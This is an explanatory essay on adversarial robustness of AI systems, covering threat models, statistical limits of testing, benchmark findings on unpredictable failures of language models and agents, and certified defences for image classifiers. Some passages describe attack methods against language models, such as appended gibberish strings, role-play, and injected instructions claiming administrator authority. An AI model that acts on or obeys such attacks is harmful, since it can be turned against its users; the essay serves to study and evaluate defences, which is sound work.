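# Adversarial robustness when a model's failures are unpredictable

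## What a robustness claim says and why predictability matters to it

An AI system is adversarially robust if it behaves as required on every allowed input, including inputs that an opponent picks to make it fail. Early work in the field dealt with narrow cases, such as a spammer rewording a message until a filter lets it through, or a researcher making tiny changes to a photograph's pixels so that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories) gives the wrong answer. The same problem now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, where an opponent may want help with a weapon or may want to turn an assistant against its user.

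A robustness claim means little without stated limits on the attacker. Researchers call these limits a threat model, which covers what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they have. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) sorts attackers by knowledge, from those who can only send queries and read the replies to those who have the model's full parameters and training data. Maloyan also limits the attacker's queries, computation and time. An attack that exceeds the stated limits does not refute the claim, however much harm it does.

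### The worst case and the average

Maloyan gives the definition in one line. Let *f* be the model, and let Risk(*a*, *f*) be the expected damage from an attack *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

robustness(*f*) = 1 − the largest Risk(*a*, *f*) over all allowed attacks *a*

The risk of an attack is its probability of success multiplied by the severity of the result. If every success counts as full damage, a robustness score of 0.9 means that the best allowed attack works 10% of the time. Weaker attacks don't affect the score. Maloyan also defines a vulnerability index, which averages over a stated mix of attacks and can differ widely from the robustness score. For example, if ninety-nine out of a hundred attacks never work and one always does, the average success rate is 1%, but the robustness score is zero.

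Accuracy is an average over inputs. A system that fails on exactly one of a million equally common inputs has an accuracy of 99.9999%, but it fails every time against an opponent who knows that input and can choose it. Real systems show the same gap between average-case and worst-case performance. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, an adversary can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing. The guide therefore treats robustness as a separate measure from performance.

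How hard the worst case is to find depends on the threat model. In the classic image problem, the attacker may change each pixel by a small amount, for example 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why researchers have found no comparable limit for language models. With a classifier, the right answer depends on the original image, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer from a language model is forbidden whatever the prompt, so any prompt is a possible attack. Researchers almost always leave the input unlimited, and some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. Calling a language model robust when its input is unlimited is a claim about every text a person could type into it.

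### Failure modes, and three meanings of "predictable"

A failing input is a single input on which the system breaks its required behaviour. A failure mode is a kind of failure with a shared cause or pattern. Reliability engineers have long organised their work around failure modes, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this practice to AI by listing the ways a system can fail, the cause of each, the signs that would reveal it, and the controls that would prevent it or limit the damage. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A developer who recognises the mode (old documents reaching users) can add a check on document versions, which deals with many failing inputs, including ones nobody has seen yet. If the developer knows only that one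 question got a bad answer, they can correct that answer but have learned little about how the system will handle the next question.

A failure is predictable if somebody can foresee it from known features of the input or the situation. The word has several senses, and in practice a failure can be predictable in one sense but not in another.

One kind of predictability is getting the same result on repeated runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and current models still do this on some easy tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this consistency for agents, meaning language models that use tools and act over several steps. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if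 the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64.

An agent should also get the same result on similar inputs. If it can handle "cancel my subscription", it should be able to handle "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. If the ratio is low, a pass on one wording is weak evidence that the agent will pass on another.

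The broadest sense concerns a known range within which the system works. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues separate three goals for AI systems. A provably valid system is correct on every input, a probably valid one is correct on average, and a predictably valid one is a system for which someone can predict, precisely and reliably, where it will be correct and safe. They illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. Car A does badly on winding roads and car B in fog, while the performance of cars C and D depends on both. No simple formula based on fog and how winding the road is can capture when cars E and F fail. The owner of car A can avoid mountain roads, but the owner of car F takes a risk on every trip and can't use the average to decide which trips to skip.

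Zhou and colleagues define a working range as a set of situations in which average performance reaches a chosen level and the error of the forecasts stays below another chosen level. A system that is not robust can still be useful if its working range is known. In one experiment they describe, a small predictor estimated in advance how likely versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, were to succeed at data-formatting tasks. Refusing every task with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and gave up only 1.5% of the correct answers.

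A predictable system can still perform badly, as a program that sends every customer complaint to the wrong department does. Predictability also depends on who is predicting, since Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the smallest forecasting error that any predictor of a given type and budget can reach. Failures that look random to a tester with two measurements and a simple formula may follow a rule that someone with better tools can find. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that Zhou and colleagues summarise, unaided participants forecast when an AI system would succeed with an average squared error of about 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time. A well-calibrated predictor scored 0.15.

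Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system whose failures people can expect to one whose failures are rare but impossible to foresee. Their study covers natural variation and accidental faults, but not attackers. With an attacker present, the preference holds only if the system can refuse to operate outside the conditions it is known to handle, because a known weakness is as useful to the attacker as to the owner. If car A is known to fail on winding roads, someone who wants it to crash will send it up one.

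### The argument in steps

The case against robustness claims for systems with unpredictable failures runs as follows.

1. A claim of adversarial robustness covers every input that the threat model allows.
2. Evidence for a claim about every input must come from a test of all of them, from a mathematical proof, or from a known pattern that carries results from tested inputs to untested ones.
3. For systems that take images or free text, nobody can test all the inputs.
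4. Where failures are unpredictable, nobody knows a pattern that would carry the results across.
5. Without a proof, then, testing cannot establish that such a system is robust.

Simple counting supports the third premise. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just twenty tokens. Rando and colleagues call the space of inputs "virtually infinite", and in practice a tester can treat it as infinite.

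The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and air-bag testing shows what it would mean for that premise to be false. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock mention that manufacturers test air bags by measuring inflation time and fill capacity in the laboratory over a range of temperatures. A few tests are enough because the conditions are easy to define and recreate, and because engineers understand the pattern a gas follows between one tested temperature and the next. Kalra and Paddock contrast the air bag with the self-driving car, which is far more complex and operates in conditions too diverse to specify in advance.

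Language models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular skills can improve abruptly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare the contrast to weather, where seasonal averages can be predictable even when daily conditions are not. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction between a predictable average and an unpredictable particular case still applies. It also matters for safety, because the models accept any text and a developer can release one without knowing how it behaves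 on untested inputs. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic.

The argument does not apply to proofs, as the fifth step allows. For some image classifiers, researchers can supply a certificate, a mathematical proof that no input within a stated range changes the system's output. The certificate holds whether or not anyone could have foreseen the failures outside that range. A proof requires a formal statement of what is to be proved, which is difficult for language models because, as Rando and colleagues note, "harmful" has no formal definition for their answers. Researchers have also proved theorems about the limits of any fixed set of safeguards.

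This argument concerns only evidence, so a system that nobody can show to be robust might still be robust. Predictability also comes in degrees, and a partial pattern supports a partial claim. A developer who can show that a chatbot fails only in very long conversations has good reason to claim that it is robust in short ones. A statistical claim about how often failures occur in ordinary use needs much less evidence than a claim about every input.

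### How much a run of clean tests can support

The simplest statistical claim rests on the rule of three. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To derive this, suppose each test fails with probability *p*, so that all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the *p* that makes this probability 0.05. The confidence level means that if the true rate were any higher, all *n* tests would pass less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

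Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests on a chatbot and sees no failures. The rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a thousand. If people then use the chatbot a million times, the tests don't rule out 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

With few tests the limit is very loose. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that language models can recognise but fail to produce, draws 20 samples per word. By its calculation, a word missed in all 20 could still have a rate of about 14% per draw. A word that the model would produce one time in ten is missed in all 20 samples 12% of the time.

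Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly two hundred times the human rate.

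A test with no deaths also requires the fewest miles. If the cars do sometimes kill people, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% means driving until 96 deaths have occurred. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common (77 reported per 100 million miles), and a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Test driving therefore works for frequent failures but becomes impractical for rare ones, and the cars' safety gets harder to measure as it improves.

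Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before release, and they assumed a fleet of 100 cars. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, asks why anyone should assume so few, since 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would in practice consist of cars already on sale, so it could not provide evidence before release. In the same thread, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation and states its assumption that the system and the way people use it stay the same throughout.

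That assumption is demanding for AI. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid once the model, its instructions or its tools change. If a car's software is updated in the third year of a driving test, the miles driven before the update may no longer count as evidence. Companies that sell access to language models often update them without announcement, as Rando and colleagues complain, so an outside tester may not know that new evidence is needed.

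Tests can also easily fail to be independent. For example, 3,000 prompts might be made from 30 templates, with 100 small variations on each. If the model treats all the variations on a template alike, the prompts amount to roughly 30 independent tests rather than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

### Attackers search and do not sample

Even with a large and independent set of tests on an unchanging system, the rule of three holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests, called the test distribution. An attacker can use other inputs. Suppose a chatbot gives forbidden help whenever a message ends in a particular string of twenty characters, which ordinary users never type. Three million tests on ordinary messages with no failures would put the failure rate for such messages below one in a million, and that figure would be correct. An attacker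 who finds the string would still succeed every time. This example is simplified, but Rando and colleagues list gibberish strings added to the end of a request among the attacks that have worked on language models.

Attackers may find failures that testers cannot foresee. The rule of three does cover an attacker who knows no more than the testers and can only try ordinary messages at random, because that attacker is drawing from the test distribution. If the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a hundred such attempts succeeds is at most about 10%. But the defender's claim requires that there be no failing inputs at all, so an attacker needs to find only one. The attacker can also learn from each attempt, keeping what nearly worked and building on it. With an image classifier whose parameters are open to inspection, the attacker can calculate which change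 to each pixel will do the most damage. Text does not permit such smooth adjustments, and Rando and colleagues reported that automatic searches on language models performed close to random search. People did better, using role-play, long conversations and ordinary persuasion.

Robustness is defined by the most damaging of all allowed attacks, but testers only know the most damaging one they have tried. If that attack works 5% of the time, the true maximum is at least 5%, so a measured robustness score is an upper limit on the real one. Although a successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, failed attacks support it only to the extent that testers have reason to think they searched well.

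Developers test and strengthen their systems in several ways, which differ mainly in how hard anyone searches for failures. A static test set is a fixed list of inputs, chosen before the defence under test was known. It takes little effort to rerun and lets researchers compare systems, but passing it gives little evidence about inputs outside the list. In red teaming, paid staff or volunteers try to make a system fail before real opponents do, and the result depends on their skill and the time they have. In adversarial training, developers find inputs on which the model fails and train it on them. This protects against new attacks only to the extent that they share a pattern with the old ones, which is the fourth premise. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method to defeat it. Rando and colleagues observe that language-model defences use approaches including adversarial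 training, and that the original evaluations of some defences overestimated their robustness.

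## Easy tasks that strong models still fail now and then

Language models can be better at very hard tasks than at some easy ones. AI systems now help produce computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Yet models from several companies give the wrong answer when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many aren't steaming. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged". Even without an attacker, testers can measure how predictable such failures are by giving models simple tasks many times and recording which tasks they fail.

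Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied several families of models and found that tasks people find easy were also easier for the models. But users could not rely on the larger and more heavily trained versions in any range of easy tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so evidence about current models has to come from newer tests.

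### How Google built an exam of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts that need no special knowledge. They started from social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. From these and other examples, they listed 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and sorting lists, and wrote new questions for each.

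The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that anyone could relate to it, and that a failure by a leading model would be shocking. The team then wrote four variations on each question, changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture but testing the same skill at the same difficulty. Each variation also had to make at least one model fail.

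This produced 315 families of five prompts. Four people answered the original question in each family, using pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people got the original right, and another 115 after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults. They then cut one variation from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four prompts.

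People also made mistakes. On average, they correctly answered 80.3% of the 315 original questions and 90.8% of the 136 kept in the exam, typically taking about a minute per question. The second figure is higher partly because the filter removed the questions people found hardest. The volunteers did not answer the variations or the same question repeatedly, so we can't compare their consistency with the models'.

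### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers usually score a model by the share of questions it gets right on a single try. By repeating each question, they can also calculate pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, to see whether the model can do a task at all. To see whether a user can depend on the model, they can calculate pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* tries succeed.

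Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt *n* = 6 times and counted the number of correct answers, *c*. If *k* of the six runs are drawn at random, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in five runs out of six. Its single-try score is 83%. Any four of the runs include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

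Kelly and colleagues score a family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, which gives the probability that 16 runs (four on each prompt) are all correct. This is a demanding test, since a single failure in a family's 24 runs lowers its score to 33%. But six runs per prompt are still few, since a model that fails a prompt 39% of the time would get all six right about one time in twenty.

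The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and each solved at least one prompt in every family. When all 16 runs had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew under this stricter requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind across all 16.

Much of this drop comes from requiring every try to be right. If a model gets each try right with probability 0.97 and its errors are independent, it will get 16 in a row right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The measured average is much higher, so the errors must cluster. The table compares the measured results with two calculations from the published scores. One assumes all errors are independent. The other raises the average pass^4 to the fourth power, which allows errors to cluster within a prompt but not across a family.

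| Model | One try | 16 runs if all errors were independent | 16 runs if errors clustered only within prompts | 16 runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

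For Gemini 4 Carbon, clustering within prompts accounts for about 29 of the 32 points between the figure that assumes independent failures and the measured one, and clustering across families adds about three. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of errors that repeat. It scored 97.9% for at least one success in four tries and 97.5% for success on all four, so it got nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall over 16 runs came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

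### Failures repeat on one prompt but rarely spread to similar ones

A tester who has seen a model fail a prompt several times can expect it to fail that prompt again, and other companies' models will often fail it too. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three variations together produced 11 failures in 324 runs. This imbalance could mean that the answer key was wrong, but Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand. They accept that a few ambiguous prompts or wrong answers may remain, and these would matter most for the best models, which make few other errors.

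The same tester would learn much less about similar prompts. The team designed the four prompts in each family to test one skill at one level of difficulty. Yet among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on just one prompt and solved the other three every time. The correlation between failures within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that all four prompts pass or fail together. Knowing how a model did on three of the prompts hardly improves a forecast for the fourth, which supports the premise that testers lack a pattern for predicting results on untested inputs.

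How easy people find a question is also a poor guide to how well models will do on it. Models averaged 89% on the original questions that all four volunteers solved and 93% on those that one volunteer got wrong. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while models did the reverse. All these questions were chosen to make models fail, so the results cannot show how human and machine difficulty are related in general, and they do not refute the 2024 finding that tasks easy for people are also easier for models.

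The type of task does help predict failures. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, mostly from misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, though a second one assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Images appeared in 58% of the prompts, so most errors would have involved images even if failures were spread evenly. Allowing for this, prompts with images still led to wrong answers at least about twice as often as prompts without them.

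More reasoning helped far more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-run score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A company using this model could reasonably let it sort lists and have a person count objects in photographs. Dividing the work this way would help less with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about as well on vision (90.2%) as on reasoning and language (88.9%).

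### What it means to select prompts that models have failed

Kelly and colleagues say they chose prompts to expose blind spots and did not sample them evenly from ordinary queries, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Estimating an everyday rate would require knowing how common such prompts are. For example, if one easy question in ten were like those in the exam and models never failed the other nine, a 3% error rate on the exam would mean a 0.3% error rate on easy questions overall.

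The filter also let in both prompts that made a model fail every time and prompts that a model had failed only once. If each of the five models failed a certain question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tries, four per model, would be 64%, so the question would probably get through.

This affects comparisons with the older models used for selection, including GPT-5.5, which scored 84.5% on a single try. Some of its errors during selection were bad luck that would not recur, but others helped decide which questions stayed in the exam. Its score is therefore probably lower than it would be on fresh questions of the same kind, and the gap between it and its successors overstates the progress since. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so their errors did not affect which questions the team wrote. However, results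 from the evaluated models did inform the later audit and the choice of which variation to cut. The newer models may also share weaknesses with the five used for selection.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a similar fall in scores when the wording of instructions changed. It compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score over near-identical versions of each instruction. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. The drop therefore also occurs outside Google's questions, though its size depends on the model and the task.

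### Agents have gained accuracy faster than reliability

Agents have more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, but only the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified.

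The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the order of data fields. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "robustness" to mean steady performance under accidental changes like these, which is a much weaker property than adversarial robustness.

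Their predictability metrics measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it gives an 80% chance of success. It discriminates well if it is higher for tasks the agent gets right than for those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

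Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones) did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

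Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another explanation is the formula for consistency, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. When that rate rises from 10% to 50%, consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 when the rate reaches 90%. Consistency should therefore lag somewhat behind accuracy while agents go from nearly always failing many tasks to sometimes succeeding, and the lag could shrink as they master those tasks. The formula does not explain the trouble with reworded instructions, which Rabanser and colleagues measure separately.

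It is easier to predict which tasks an agent will fail than which attempts at a given task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a programming task, available before the agent starts work. Given a random success and a random failure, it ranks them correctly 84% of the time, which is within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent as it works. But a predictor can reach such a score by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a predictor could help a company decide which jobs to give an agent, but would be of little use for stopping a bad run on a job that usually goes well.

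### Steady errors and scattered errors

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each try. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" with no consistent goal. They split a model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance, the spread of its answers around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

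Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with options A to D ten times, and gets the right answer, A, four times. If the other six answers are all B, its incoherence is 0.4. If they are split evenly between B, C and D, its incoherence is 0.6. These figures use squared error, one of three versions the team tried. The model is right equally often in both cases, but its errors are harder to foresee in the second.

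Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this, and the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors were more scattered in the long attempts.

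The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the extra scatter in that comparison might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. This is a fair objection to the paper's account of how models behave in general. It matters less for planning tests, because testers can still expect repeated runs to disagree more when the model reasons at length.

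The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions, but on the hardest ones scatter stayed the same or increased. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that the share of squared error due to variance rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. This is weak evidence about the largest systems because the models tested were small and error was measured against a stronger model's predictions.

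Critics objected most to the paper's conclusions about safety. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with very little error counts as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance. The example above shows a related problem. With squared error, if a model's wrong answer is always the same, its incoherence equals its success rate. A model that is right nine times in ten and gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails would score 0.9, although an observer knows exactly what its error will be. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the content of an error is unpredictable.

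Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein called the effect of task length "extremely robust" and argued that inconsistent errors are safer, because a model that strays from its training goal will not pursue the same wrong goal each time. That may be true of a model with its own goals, but when the errors are ordinary mistakes, a consistent one is often easier to deal with because the owner can find it once and guard against it.

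Another objection, from Kinne's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026), is that the method measures errors only against benchmark labels, such as the official answer to a test question, and so would miss a model that passes its tests while its answers in real use gradually move away from the facts. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting this kind of drift, and so has an interest in the argument. But Hägele and colleagues also say that they need well-defined targets, which limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. Steady drift would show up as bias if the labels were up to date, but much open-ended work has no such labels.

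Scattered errors have the practical advantage that averaging reduces them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging would help with the prompts in Google's exam that models fail only sometimes, but not with those they fail every time. Averaging is also hard to use with agents, because an agent usually cannot undo an action such as deleting a file and try again.

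### What the results imply about deliberate attack

None of these studies included an attacker searching for failures, but some of the failures they found would be useful to one. If the required behaviour is to count objects correctly and the threat model allows ordinary pictures, a single miscounted picture shows that the system is not robust. An attacker could reuse a steady failure, possibly against several companies' models, as with the variation that 15 of 18 models failed. With a scattered failure, the attacker could keep trying until it occurred, since the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts.

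The scores do not measure how well a model resists attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is an average over 136 families that Google chose, not a worst case. The exam also tests whether models answer harmless questions correctly. These studies did not test whether models under attack refuse to help with a weapon or ignore instructions hidden in a web page, so a model could get every exam question right and still fail under a determined attack.

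*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) comes closest to an attack. Golsefid made 4,473 tests from 100 school mathematics problems and ran them on four older models. Some tests added spelling mistakes or irrelevant sentences, and others added instructions that conflicted with the task, from mild suggestions to commands that claimed to come from an administrator. Conflicting instructions pushed all four models below 80% of their normal accuracy at some level of severity, while the models differed in which of the other changes they could handle. Golsefid did not revise the instructions in response to a model's answers. An attacker who did revise them might succeed with much milder wording, or might find a way past a model that had handled every one of Golsefid's tests.

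## Image classifiers: proofs for one kind of change, failures under others

Research on image classifiers has centred on attackers since 2013, when two papers showed that tiny changes to a picture's pixels could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) includes one that a classifier labels "traffic light", although it still looks like an ox, with only some faint distortion in the sky.

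For pictures, researchers usually define the threat model as a limit on the size of the change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attack changes some of these numbers, and a norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The pictures within a chosen distance ε of the original form a norm ball. A classifier is robust at a picture if it gives the right label everywhere in the ball, and its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures at which it is robust.

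*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains why researchers settled on small norm balls. If the ball is small enough, people agree that every picture in it shows the same thing, so nobody has to judge each attack separately. The paper also calls these balls "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". The full set of pictures that show the same thing, such as an ox, is much larger, and nobody has a formula for its shape.

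Between 2013 and 2020, researchers published many defences against changes of this kind, and stronger attacks soon defeated most of them. An early form of adversarial training stopped the simplest attack, which alters the picture in one step, but failed against attacks that take several. Attacks also defeated defences based on distillation (training one network on another's outputs). In 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke a group of defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, including some that compressed the picture or added randomness before classifying it. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard, adopted a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, which had given lower robustness figures than the original papers for almost every defence. Defences for language models later followed much the same pattern.

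Stronger forms of adversarial training have held up better. In April 2026, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, correctly labelled 93.68% of ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attack. The model dates from 2024, and its training data included 300 million synthetic pictures. The runner-up scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its defence reduced this to 73.10%.

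A leaderboard of this kind also fixes the size of the allowed change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied that size in *Adversarial Frontiers*, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They also assembled a set of attacks from a larger pool. On most of the classifiers held back for testing, this set came at least as close as AutoAttack to the strongest results the whole pool could produce. This is a better test, but a new attack from outside the pool could still lower the scores. As Goodfellow and Papernot argue, a security guarantee requires a proof.

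### A certificate from random noise

Proving things directly about a neural network is hard. By 2019, exact methods could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal units, and those networks had to be trained in ways that limited what they could learn. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the difficulty by proving something about a vote. Their method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier:

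1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run each noisy copy through an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier.
3. Return the label that wins the most votes.

Let *p*A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *p*B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the same label wins for every altered picture within an ℓ2 distance of

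*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. If an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. When the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so few votes can change. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all the base classifiers matching the known *p*A, the one that would lose the most votes divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. For that classifier, a shift of length *d* reduces the winning label's share of the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ), where Φ turns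 a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of length 1 cuts the share from 99% to 63%, and the share reaches 50% at 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same *p*A does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the base classifier, because for any longer shift, some base classifier with the same two probabilities would change its vote.

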